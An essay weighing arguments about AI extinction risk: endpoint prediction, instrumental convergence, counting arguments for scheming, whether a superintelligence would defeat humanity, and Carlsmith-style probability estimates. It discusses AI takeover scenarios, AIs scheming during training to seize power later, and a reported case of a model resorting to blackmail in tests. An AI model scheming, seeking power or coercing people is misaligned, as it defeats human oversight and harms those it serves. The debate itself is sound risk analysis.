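Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, searched Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the phrase "easy call" and listed a dozen examples. They include the predictions that your next lottery ticket will lose, that the chess program Stockfish will beat you, that artificial minds will exceed human ones, and that a superintelligence will leave no survivors on Earth. One of the twelve, that the flight attendant Vesna Vulović would die when her plane broke apart in the air in 1972, was wrong. She lived, and Yudkowsky and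 Soares mention her as a reason for hope. The list mixes predictions that people have tested many times, such as the chess one, with predictions about a machine that nobody has built.

Several of these are endpoint predictions: they forecast where a process ends but not the path it takes. The book's introduction gives two everyday cases in which "we know where almost all paths lead". You will almost certainly not win the lottery, although nobody knows which numbers you will choose or which will come up. An ice cube dropped into hot water will melt, even though nobody can work out where each molecule will go.

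Their other main example is chess. They say that they could not predict Stockfish's moves in a match against them but could easily predict the winner (*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the companion website for *If Anyone Builds It*). Yudkowsky made the same comparison in a TED talk to explain why he would not describe how a war with a smarter AI would go.

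The middle part of *If Anyone Builds It* does describe such a war, in a story about an AI called Sable. But Yudkowsky and Soares say in the book's *Resources for Part II* that the story "isn't a prediction" and that things could go many other ways. So finding one of Sable's steps implausible doesn't refute their argument.

### Vingean uncertainty

The idea behind the chess example is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. He once tried to write something like a story about the first person with artificially amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell rejected it, writing "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author cannot work out what a much cleverer character would do without being that clever.

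*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. If you could always predict Deep Blue's next move, you could play as well as it did by making the same moves. Its programmers gave up that ability when they made it better at chess than themselves, but they still knew it would try to win. Vingean uncertainty means being less sure what a more intelligent agent will do but more sure of the outcome.

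A thought experiment in the same article shows how this can be rational. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and you give each a probability of 5%. Another player, RandomBlue, chooses its moves at random according to your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players on every turn, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably seen something you missed, and you should expect to lose sooner, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. You draw different conclusions because you know that Deep Blue picks its moves to win, which a list of move probabilities leaves out.

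So the distinction between predicting actions and predicting outcomes is sound, at least in games complicated enough for superhuman play. But it depends on knowing what the player is trying to do. Suppose someone altered a chess engine so that it played just as cleverly for some other result, such as losing quickly or keeping all its pawns. If you didn't know about the change, you could still be confident that the engine would achieve its goal, but you could no longer say what that goal was. Yudkowsky and Soares write on their website that the smarter an AI is, the easier it is to predict that it will reach "whatever destination" it was steering toward. The chess example therefore supports confidence in a superintelligence's abilities, but it doesn't help predict the destination, which Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody can predict.

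### The argument in premises

To get from an unknown destination to human extinction, Yudkowsky and Soares need several claims, which one can set out like this:

1. Nobody can predict which goals today's training methods would produce in a superintelligence.
2. Most possible goals, if a superintelligence pursued them, would leave no room for humans.
3. Training does not favor the goals that people could survive.
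4. If its goals conflicted with human survival, the AI would win.

If all four claims are true, anyone who builds a superintelligence this way will almost certainly kill everyone. But only the first is a statement of ignorance. A person can accept it and still reject any of the other three, which are forecasts.

Let s be the probability that training produces goals people could survive, and w the probability that the AI wins if it doesn't. Then the probability of extinction, if someone builds the AI, is

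(1 − s) × w

If s is 5% and w is 95%, the result is about 90%. If both are 50%, it is 25%. To reach 99%, s must be at most 1% and w at least 99%, and they can't both be at those limits, though 0.5% and 99.5% would be enough. The claim that nobody can predict a superintelligence's goals doesn't determine either number.

The value of s depends on premises 2 and 3 together. Suppose training could produce a million different goals and people could survive only a hundred of them. If each goal were equally likely, s would be 0.01%. If training made each survivable goal ten thousand times as likely as each fatal one, s would be about 50%, and with a factor of a million it would be about 99%. Training often achieves much larger factors than these. For example, language models mostly write correct English, even though almost every possible string of letters is gibberish.

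### What makes an endpoint predictable

In each of the book's everyday examples, people know why nearly all the paths lead to the same outcome, and they can name a change that would make the prediction wrong.

| Prediction | Why the endpoint is predictable | A change that would spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| The ice cube will melt | Heat flows from the water into the ice, and melted arrangements of the molecules vastly outnumber frozen ones | Putting the glass in a freezer |
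| Your ticket will lose | The odds are known and the draw is fair | Someone rigging the draw for your numbers |
| Stockfish will win | The rules are fixed, its aim is known, and both sides start with equal forces | Giving it only a king |

In a lottery where players pick six numbers out of 49, there are 13,983,816 combinations. If a friend bribed the operator to draw your numbers, there would be just as many combinations, but you would probably win. The number of losing combinations makes a win unlikely only if the draw doesn't favor your combination, and premise 3 is the corresponding assumption in the argument about AI. Lottery companies design and check their machines to make every combination equally likely, but nobody designs AI training to do the same for goals.

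Quirk, who found much of the book convincing, complained that the physics comparison implies a "natural law" level of confidence. That seems right. Yudkowsky and Soares could apply well-established laws of thermodynamics to the ice cube, but they have no comparable law about the goals of trained machines.

Matthew Barnett, one of the three critics quoted earlier, made a similar objection in an online discussion. He accepted that chemists can often predict the final state of a reaction more easily than its intermediate stages, because they have strong theoretical and experimental reasons to expect an equilibrium (a state the system settles into and stays in). But he had yet to see a compelling argument that the arrival of advanced AI leads to a particular equilibrium regardless of how people develop it. Even if it did, he added, one would need further evidence that everybody is dead in that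 equilibrium.

The chemistry example came from someone defending Yudkowsky, who also gave one about radioactivity. You can't predict when an atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but you can be very sure that it will have decayed after an hour. The chance that it survives sixty half-lives is 1 in 2⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion. These examples show that distant outcomes aren't always harder to predict than near ones. But they don't answer Barnett's argument, because scientists have measured what drives both processes.

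One could argue for eventual catastrophe by analogy with the radioactive atom. If AI had a 2% chance of killing everyone each year, the total risk over a century would be about 87%, even though nobody could name the year. But the atom's eventual decay is predictable because its chance of decaying stays the same. If people learned from experience and halved the yearly risk every decade, the total risk would never rise much above 33%. Someone who expects the yearly risk to stay constant, or to grow as AI improves, has to argue for that.

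Another person in the discussion pointed to Leonardo da Vinci, who guessed from the example of birds that people would one day fly. That is a fair example of an easy call, and the same reasoning supports the claim that machines will eventually surpass human intelligence, since brains show that intelligence is physically possible. Barnett agreed with that claim and that superintelligence could be dangerous, but he thought these points fell well short of justifying a probability of doom above 80%.

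Barnett also asked what corresponds to the chessboard. A chess game has two players, and one can win only if the other loses. He wanted to know why relations with advanced AI would be like that, why all humans would be on one side and all AIs on the other, and whether "winning" means ending up with more resources than people or killing them. If an AI's goals are unknown, so are the answers to these questions, unless nearly all goals lead to the same kind of conflict.

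### Whether most goals leave room for people

The usual reason for thinking that they do is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same things useful. Arbital illustrates it with a giant alien machine. A visitor might not know what the machine was for, but could see from its superconducting cables that it was moving electricity efficiently. In the same way, an AI with the goal of proving theorems and one with the goal of making paperclips would both benefit from more energy and computers. People need some of the same resources, and they might switch the AI off or build a rival. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, describes human extinction as "a side effect" of an AI's pursuit of something that would look pointless to us.

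This makes premise 2 more than a guess, but philosophers disagree about how much it supports. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he warns that the claim may not predict much, because without knowing an agent's final goals, one can't always tell which option would give it more power. For example, whether an AI would gain more power by controlling a bank or a laboratory depends on what it wants to do.

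So ignorance of an AI's goals, which Yudkowsky and Soares stress, can also make it harder to predict how the AI will behave while pursuing them. Tarsney finds the idea more useful for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, since complete control helps with almost any goal. Premise 2 is therefore stronger if premise 4 is true, and doubts about whether an AI could take over also weaken the case that it would try.

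Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more skeptical. He argues that the case for existential risk needs a strong version of instrumental convergence and that none of the leading defenses establishes it. Those defenses include mathematical results, particularly those of Alexander Turner and colleagues, that aim to prove that power-seeking is the norm. If he is right, nobody has shown that power-seeking AI is likely enough to support the argument, though that is not evidence that an AI would refrain from seeking power.

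An AI could also have goals that people would dislike but survive. For example, it might take most of the solar system's resources but leave the Earth alone because it slightly preferred to. Yudkowsky and Soares think even such a small preference would be unlikely to arise by accident. That is a claim about how AIs get their preferences, which is the subject of premise 3.

### Whether training favors survivable goals

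Yudkowsky and Soares give reasons for premise 3. Developers make an AI by gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers so that the AI does slightly better on its training tasks. Nobody writes the goals in. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*. Natural selection favored squirrels that left more descendants, but the squirrels it produced don't want descendants. They have an urge to hoard nuts, which was easier to evolve than an understanding of winter. People evolved a taste for sugar rather than for nutrition, and once they could make sweets, that taste no longer reliably led them to nutritious food.

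Another page on the If Anyone Builds It site gives a simpler example of why an AI might not want what its developers trained it to want. An AI that learned to paint your barn red might care about red barns, or it might like bright colors, smooth arm movements or your approving looks. Any of these motives would get the barn painted, but they could lead to very different behavior once the AI was much more powerful.

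Barnett and colleagues think evolution is the wrong comparison. Evolution can only change genes, and genes contain none of what an animal learns during its life, so it influences motives rather indirectly. Gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network that produces the behavior. They think this is closer to how a human brain learns, and people often absorb the values around them. A child who grows up where everyone thinks it immoral to charge interest will probably think so too. If this comparison is better, developers will get roughly what they train for more often than evolution did. But they may still not get exactly what they train for, and even if they do, it may not be safe in a superintelligence.

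The two sides also disagree about what present AIs show. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that modern AIs are helpful most of the time, but say that the edge cases are what matter. They list several, including blackmail by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. But they call language models "noisy sources of evidence" when the models seem friendly, because companies train them to sound that way. Barnett and colleagues reply that these failures are recognizably human, so they hardly show that AIs have alien motives.

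Counting the failures and ignoring the friendliness looks like selective skepticism. A person can reasonably give the failures more weight, but it is inconsistent to treat every failure as informative and every success as worth nothing. Suppose that an AI with good motives would resort to blackmail in 1% of tests of a certain kind, and an AI with alien motives in 10%. The AI with alien motives is then ten times as likely to blackmail, so a case of blackmail is strong evidence of alien motives. The AI with good motives is only 1.1 times as likely to get through a test without blackmail (99% against 90%), so a clean result is weak evidence of good motives. Even so, about 24 clean results would cancel out one case of blackmail if the tests were independent. Clean results would count for less if the AI could tell it was in a test, because it might then behave well whatever its motives.

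### Counting arguments

A counting argument infers that an outcome is likely because it can happen in many more ways than the alternatives. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticized such reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (AI Optimists, 2024). They were responding to an argument in AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith's report on scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. The argument is that a great many goals would give an AI a reason to scheme, and only a few specific ones would make it behave well without scheming, so training will probably produce a schemer.

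Belrose and Pope answered with a parody of this argument. A neural network can fit its training examples by learning the general rule or by overfitting, which means getting those examples right but doing badly on new ones. There are far more ways to overfit, since an overfitted network can give any answer to new examples. By the same reasoning, training should nearly always produce networks that overfit.

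They illustrate this with a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples, out of 100 million possible pairs. The number of functions that get all 992 examples right has more than 430 million digits. Networks trained this way do learn to add, even though the share of those functions that would also get at least half of the new sums right is too small for ordinary mathematical software to calculate.

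Normal training tends to find networks that do well on new examples, even though bad networks exist. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that got nearly all their training examples right but did little better than chance on new ones. Many of these were close neighbors of the network that normal training found, which scored 98.5% on new examples. Belrose and Pope conclude that people should give a very low probability, perhaps 0.1% or less, to AIs spontaneously becoming schemers.

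The main reply, from the AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Steven Byrnes, is that the parody counts the functions a network could compute when it should count the ways of building the network. Suppose a program has 100 bits of memory. A table of the training answers takes up 60 bits, leaving 40 that can hold anything, so there are 2⁴⁰ versions of it. A general rule for addition takes up 20 bits, leaving 80, so there are 2⁸⁰ versions, about a trillion times as many. Counted this way, networks should tend to learn the simple rule, as they do in practice. On this view, counting and simplicity are two forms of the same argument, and the success of neural networks doesn't refute it.

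If so, the parody fails, but the case for scheming still depends on bad goals being easier to specify than good ones. Byrnes thinks they are, because helpfulness has to be described specifically and an arbitrary goal does not. He adds that nearly every goal fits the training data if the AI is clever enough to scheme, because giving the right answers is its best way to survive training, whatever its goal.

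Others in the discussion of the AI Optimists essay were less sure, and one cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023). The researchers trained an AI on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to go right instead of to get the coin. Placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of the training games was enough to fix this. An enormous number of strange goals would also have fitted those games, but the AI learned the intended one. Byrnes answers that an AI that simple couldn't have schemed, so its behavior is little evidence about one that could. He also accepts that counting arguments provide negligible evidence of doom if scheming is unlikely for other reasons.

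Carlsmith's own reply was more modest. In his example, Bob went to a restaurant in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Knowing only this, you should think it quite likely that he ate Chinese food. Learning that Bob once went golfing, even though the town had far more cinemas than golf courses, shouldn't change your mind much. But if you learn that he loves Mexican food, you should largely disregard the count. Similarly, Carlsmith thinks counting justifies taking scheming seriously while people know little about what training favors, and he would readily give up the counting argument for better evidence.

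This seems the most reasonable version, but it is much weaker than premise 3. In his report, Carlsmith says that the possibility of scheming should get "substantive weight", which could mean 20% or 50%, but hardly the 99% or more that Yudkowsky and Soares need to be nearly certain. To justify that figure, they have to rely mostly on the evidence from evolution and from present AIs.

### Whether the AI would win

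Yudkowsky and Soares say it is "a very easy call" that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but that how it would do so is hard to predict. They compare humanity to the Aztecs facing guns. Quirk thought the chapter making this argument was one of the strongest, partly because there are many possible ways to win and the AI needs only one.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks this is the weakest part of Yudkowsky and Soares's case. In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, he points out that their book contains a reason to doubt it. They write that if evolution ran again in similar circumstances, it might produce something quite different from a peacock, and that nobody could predict the details "no matter how clever you are". But they also guess that a superintelligence could "crack the secrets of DNA" within a week and design living things to order. Lee thinks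 that organisms, wars and elections may be too complicated for any mind to predict or control fully, and that even a very intelligent AI would have to do experiments, which are slow and often go wrong.

Lee's argument applies the symmetry test well. If complexity prevents people from predicting an AI, it may also prevent an AI from predicting people. But the AI could do great harm without fully controlling a complicated system. Human hunters probably helped wipe out the mammoths without understanding ecology. The important question is how much better than people the AI would have to be, and neither Lee's argument nor the chess comparison settles it.

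Lee also lists ways chess differs from a real conflict. Chess players can see the whole board, the rules are simple enough for a computer to look many moves ahead, and the two sides start equal, so a small advantage in skill can decide the game. An AI trying to take over would start with far fewer resources than governments have. The physicists of the Manhattan Project were presumably better at physics than Roosevelt or Truman, but the politicians stayed in charge of the bomb.

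Lee's most interesting suggestion is that a person can have about an even chance against a chess engine by running another copy and playing the moves it recommends. So we should ask whether the best AI would be much smarter than humans advised by the second-best. Lee expects rival companies to catch up within months, and he thinks people will still be able to give copies of an AI different goals.

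If he is right about both, w could be well below 95%. But these are forecasts too, and the second comes close to assuming that premise 3 is false. Stockfish makes a good adviser because everyone knows that it is designed to win, but if training can't reliably produce a trustworthy AI, people would be taking advice from a machine they had no reason to trust.

### Yampolskiy's nines

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, links unpredictability and doom more directly. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Fridman asks how a superintelligence might kill people on a massive scale. Yampolskiy replies that "we cannot predict what a smarter system will do", and that Fridman is therefore really asking how Yampolskiy would do it. When Info-Tech interviewed him about his estimate of a 99.99% chance that AI will cause human extinction within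 a hundred years, he said to "keep adding nines". In September, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) still gave his estimate as 99% or higher.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a short proof that no one can accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence. Anyone who could would be able to make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. But he says that this doesn't rule out predicting better than chance, or predicting outcomes without the steps that lead to them. He concludes that AI can never be 100% safe and that people "can still strive for Safer AI". Bridges can't be 100% safe either, so this conclusion is far weaker than the claim that AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, which the proof doesn't support.

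In the interview with Info-Tech, he says his estimate rests on a chain of assumptions, beginning with AGI arriving and quickly leading to superintelligence. He adds a nine whenever he meets someone who expects doom for reasons independent of his own. Going from 99.99% to 99.999% cuts the chance of survival from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, so each new reason would have to leave only a 10% chance of survival by itself. The reasons would also have to be independent of each other, and they can't be if they all assume that someone builds a superintelligence. If there is a 1% chance that nobody builds one in the next hundred years, the probability that one kills everyone in that time can't be higher than 99%.

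Steady accumulation of risk wouldn't easily produce such a number either. The chance of extinction would have to be about 9% every year for the total to reach 99.99% over a century. Yampolskiy could reasonably say that the outcome is predictable even though the method isn't. But his theorem supports only the claim that the method is unpredictable, and his confidence about the outcome is far greater than his published argument justifies.

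### Where the charge of inconsistency holds

The charge of selective skepticism against Yudkowsky and Soares fails if it means that they contradict themselves. They can consistently say that an AI's goals are unpredictable and will almost certainly be fatal, just as someone can be almost sure that a lottery ticket will lose without knowing which numbers will be drawn. They also give reasons for their forecast, and the forecast would be justified if those reasons were strong enough.

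The charge is stronger when unpredictability itself is the reason to expect the worst. If nobody can predict what training will produce, nobody can be nearly certain that it won't produce a goal people could survive. To rule that out, Yudkowsky and Soares have to know something important about training and defend that knowledge against the same doubts they raise about the optimists' predictions. Evolution and present AIs both provide examples of unintended desires. These make extinction a serious possibility, and perhaps more than that, but the outcome is not nearly as well understood as melting ice. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) likewise treats the questions behind the case as unsettled.

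An optimist might expect companies to arrive at safe AI by some unforeseeable route because customers won't buy dangerous products, but that optimist also has to show why the outcome is reliable. Quirk was most persuaded by a more modest claim in their book, that "it's not an easy call that everything is going to be fine". Not knowing an AI's goals does support that claim, which a reader can accept without believing premise 3 or 4.

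## Whether doubt about one's own model should raise or lower the estimate

Any estimate of the probability of catastrophe has to allow for the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong, and people disagree about whether this should raise or lower the estimate. The LessWrong essay *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* presents the disagreement as an exchange between two imaginary people. Alice thinks that we are on course to build an AGI smarter than humans, that nobody knows how to control one or persuade people not to build it, and that every plausible scenario she has heard of ends in an AI takeover. She therefore gives a high P(doom). Bob replies that people are bad at predicting the future, especially when it involves new technologies, so her estimate should be low.

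The essay leaves the numbers in Bob's argument blank because its author has heard the argument made with very different ones. In one conversation the estimates were 0.5% and about 10%, and in another they were 10% and 90%. So 10% was overconfident in one conversation and suitably humble in the other, which suggests that humility alone doesn't determine the estimate.

### Default-success and default-failure

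The author thinks Alice and Bob agree about how hard the future is to predict but disagree about what happens by default. In a default-success situation, things go well unless several things go wrong. Modern airliners rarely crash, and when one does, it is often because independent failures coincided, such as bad weather, a communication breakdown and a pilot who didn't follow the checklist. In a default-failure situation, things go badly unless several things go right. A new computer program usually fails the first time it runs, and fixing one bug often leaves another that would have crashed it anyway.

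Computer security also fails by default, because a competent attacker looks for weaknesses and needs only one. Suppose a company's head of security thinks its system is almost certainly insecure. Telling her that she doesn't completely understand the system and might be wrong wouldn't reassure her, since a system that its own defenders don't understand is probably unsafe. The author thinks AGI resembles both the new program and the system under attack, because nobody has built AGI before and it might work against its makers.

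On this view, doubt should apply to particular parts of a forecast, and it can raise or lower the estimate of risk. Being unsure what the first AI to surpass human scientists will be like makes the author more pessimistic, because a safety plan that relies on a specific guess about that AI will probably fail. The author also doubts that governments will delay large training runs by more than ten years, but isn't certain, and so is a little more optimistic than someone sure that governments will do nothing.

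### What doubt does to the number

Let m be the probability that a person's model is right, p(in) the probability of catastrophe according to the model, and p(out) the probability of catastrophe if the model is wrong. Then the overall probability is

P = m × p(in) + (1 − m) × p(out)

Suppose Alice's model gives a 99% chance of catastrophe. The table shows her overall estimate for different amounts of trust in the model and two values of p(out).

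| Trust in the model (m) | If p(out) is 0.1% | If p(out) is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 55% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.82 | 81% | 90% |
| 0.91 | 90% | 95% |

Bob's remarks about humility concern m, how much Alice trusts her model. If he persuades her to trust it only one time in ten, her estimate should be 10% if she thinks catastrophe is very unlikely when the model is wrong, and 55% if she has no idea what happens in that case and calls it 50%. To defend a low estimate, Bob also needs a reason to think p(out), the probability of catastrophe if the model is wrong, is low, perhaps that earlier technologies seldom led to disaster.

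Doubt about a model pulls the overall estimate towards the probability one would assign if the model were wrong, so it raises some estimates and lowers others. Suppose an optimist's model gives a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, and the optimist is 90% sure of the model but thinks the chance would be 20% if it were wrong. The overall estimate is then about 2%, roughly twenty times the model's figure. Optimists who tell others to be humble about their models should do this calculation too.

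People also use humility to argue for higher numbers. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, for the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. Ed knows little about volcanoes and thinks it would be overconfident to be 99% sure that there won't be one, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. titotal also quotes a real example, in which someone on the Effective Altruism Forum thought it overconfident to put the chance of anyone deliberately steering an asteroid into the Earth this century below 1 in 10,000. But such a plot would probably need dozens of people to agree to kill billions, and hitting a planet is harder than missing it. Like Bob, who thinks a high number is arrogant, Ed hasn't said what usually happens in cases like the one he is estimating.

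The LessWrong essay sketches how someone might reach a 90% chance of catastrophe. Their model gives 99%, but the model is "almost certainly wrong". Most surprises would make things worse, though a few would help, such as strict regulation or faster progress in understanding how AIs work. Each good surprise is unlikely, but together they might add up to 10%, which leaves 90%.

This reasoning depends heavily on p(out), as the formula shows. If "almost certainly wrong" means that m is 10%, p(out) has to be 89% for the total to reach 90%, so almost all of the pessimism comes from cases where the model is wrong. That makes sense if the model is wrong only in its details. Alice might be mistaken about which company builds AGI first, and the AGI might still kill everyone. But she might also be mistaken in thinking that an AGI would have dangerous goals, and then it is hard to see why the probability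 of catastrophe should stay near 89%. A commenter on the essay compared AGI to a huge bomb made from a hypothetical chemical. In this comparison, skeptics accept that the bomb would be hard to defuse, but doubt that anyone could make or store the chemical, or that it would explode.

The author also argues that 90% is not much harder to justify than 10%, because the usual risk of extinction from a new technology is close to zero, so even someone who says 30% is relying heavily on their own reasoning. This argument has some merit, but if p(out) is 0.1%, Alice needs about 30% confidence in her model to reach an estimate of 30%, and about 91% confidence to reach 90%. Being 91% confident in an untested argument is a much stronger commitment than taking it seriously.

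### Whether anyone can know the default without a model

Another commenter objected that classifying AGI as default-failure requires a model, in particular the standard one, in which an accident produces a superintelligence with a more or less random goal. But, the commenter wrote, "that's precisely the model that is being contested". Bob doubts the model, so Alice can't answer him by classifying AGI as default-failure if her classification depends on it. The author replied that the essay was never meant to show that AGI is default-failure, and shouldn't by itself convince a skeptic that P(doom) is high.

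That reply is fair, but it limits what the essay can conclude. Bob hasn't refuted Alice's estimate by pointing out that the future is uncertain, but her comparison of AGI to a new program doesn't support it either. When a program crashes, the programmer fixes it and runs it again, and after enough attempts it usually works. Software therefore shows that first attempts tend to fail, but not that the first failure is fatal. A pessimist needs both claims, and the second depends on how powerful the first dangerous AI would be and whether people could stop it.

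The essay's Covid example has a similar gap. In February 2020, people who gave about a 90% chance that Covid would be a disaster were right, though they got many details wrong. So confident predictions of disaster aren't always foolish, even about something new. But those people had evidence that disaster was the default outcome, since the virus was already spreading and there had been earlier epidemics.

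### Carlsmith's six premises

Many people try to control their doubts about a forecast by splitting it into steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, for example, Joe Carlsmith (2021) considers whether AIs that people have lost control of will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He divides the question into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

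Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same premises to superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. Carlsmith (2023) reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People will be able to build highly capable AIs that make plans and understand power | 65% | 80% |
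| There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some will seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| They will permanently disempower almost all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied together | 5% | 0.2% |

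The superforecasters thought dangerous AIs more likely than Carlsmith did, but were much more confident that people would stop them. As Carlsmith points out, the last line of probabilities is partly a moral judgment, because it depends on how bad it would be for AIs to take over. The superforecasters' own overall estimate was 1%, five times the product of their individual answers. They also gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070. This doesn't have to match the 1%, because it has a later deadline and assumes that AGI arrives.

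Carlsmith doesn't put much weight on his exact figure. With low but plausible numbers for each premise he got about 1%, and with high ones about 40%. He says his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Companies now spend heavily on building AI agents, so the first two premises look much more likely to be true than they did in 2021. If both were certain and the other four stayed the same, the combined probability would be about 10%. Carlsmith joined the AI company Anthropic in November 2025, and wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was substantially more worried about misalignment than he thought the typical person there was.

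### The multiple-stage fallacy

Carlsmith's argument is conjunctive, so all of its premises have to be true, whereas a disjunctive argument needs only one of several things to be true. Conjunctive arguments are vulnerable to what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone splits an event into many stages, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies the probabilities to get an estimate that is far too low.

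titotal gives the example of the election forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at 2%. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6%. Trump won. Events with a probability of 2% do sometimes happen, but Silver later accepted that his reasoning had been wrong, probably because the stages weren't independent. Suppose there was an even chance that Trump's support was solid, giving him a 90% chance at each stage, or flimsy, giving him 10%. His chance at the first stage would still be 50%, but his chance of surviving all six would be about 27%. A candidate who gets through several stages has shown that his support is probably solid, so his chances at later stages should rise.

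Carlsmith says in his report that people may find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so every extra premise lowers the total. A catastrophe could also happen if one of the premises is false. For example, someone might build a dangerous AI out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. His 5% estimate is therefore a lower bound on the risk if his other numbers are right, and he would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

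He doesn't think people should stop splitting claims up. In a discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he says that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things it requires. titotal similarly defends Silver's general approach, because a candidate has to get through many stages, and ignoring that would make every brief front-runner look like a likely nominee.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares praises the report as clear and well-reasoned and agrees that the risk by 2070 is at least 5%, but he thinks Carlsmith's number is "much too low". Carlsmith's appendix has a shorter version of the argument with three premises: that the AIs will be possible, that safe ones will be much harder to build, and that unsafe ones will cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gives them 65%, 35% and 20%, which again comes to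 about 5%. Soares gives 85%, 95% and 95%, or about 77%. Both use the same three steps, so the length of the argument doesn't explain their disagreement. Soares thinks each step is more likely, and they differ most on the last.

### When survival needs many steps

Soares puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes at over 90% because he thinks survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. At least one leading developer must have a workable plan for using AGI to make the world safe, and enough time to carry it out. Researchers must notice every fatal problem early enough to solve it, largely without an AGI to study. Managers must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and nobody may leak the technology to a less careful rival.

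The table shows how much the estimate depends on which outcome requires the steps. In each row, someone assigns the same probability to each of six steps, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

| Probability of each step | Chance of catastrophe if catastrophe needs all six | Chance of catastrophe if survival needs all six |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 98% |
| 70% | 12% | 88% |
| 90% | 53% | 47% |

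A person who has no idea how likely each step is, and so assigns 50% to every one, will be almost sure of survival if the list says catastrophe requires all six steps, and almost sure of catastrophe if it says survival does. The person may feel equally humble in both cases, but the estimate depends mostly on which outcome the writer of the list decided would require all six.

Estimates of survival can repeat Silver's mistake of treating correlated steps as independent. If governments and companies are equally likely to be competent, with a 90% chance of success at each of six steps, or incompetent, with a 10% chance at each, the chance of survival is about 27%. Treating the steps as independent, with a 50% chance at each, gives 1.6%. Soares accepts that the steps are correlated, and says that listing more problems can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's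 competence. But he thinks competence is unlikely, partly because of how the United States government handled Covid. His confidence therefore depends largely on one judgment about institutions, and his long list of problems adds less than it seems to.

A list of steps can also leave out other ways to reach the same outcome. Suppose one plan for survival needs six steps, each with a 70% chance of success, so that the plan fails 88% of the time. If there are two other independent ways to survive, each with a 20% chance of working, the risk of catastrophe falls to 56%. Critics of Soares made this kind of objection, saying he hadn't allowed for a smaller disaster that frightens governments into a huge effort, or for AI that improves slowly enough for people to adapt. He thinks warnings would do little good, but the critics are right that his list of requirements doesn't by itself rule out either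 possibility.

The same correction raises the estimate when the list describes catastrophe. If one story about an AI takeover has a 12% chance of coming true, and there are two other independent ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, each with a 20% chance, the total risk is 44%. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland raises a related worry that Carlsmith estimates the chance that people will avoid a catastrophe, when he might instead estimate the chance that they will reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. If people stop one dangerous AI, a premise in Carlsmith's chain is false for that AI, but somebody could build another the following year.

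### One survey and four averages

Carlsmith gives a single number for each premise, and some people think this hides the most important uncertainty. One entrant in the Future Fund's 2022 essay contest on AI risk surveyed 42 people from blogs and forums where AI risk is a common topic, using questions based on Carlsmith's premises. Multiplying the group's typical answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI. The entrant then treated the answers as a distribution and arrived at 1.6%.

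The entrant had a computer pick one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiply the answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. Slightly more than half of the results were below 3%, but about one in twenty was 50% or higher. Low answers have a large effect because high answers can't offset them. If four steps have a probability of 60% and a fifth has 10%, the product is about 1.3%, and even a sixth step with a probability of 100% would not raise it.

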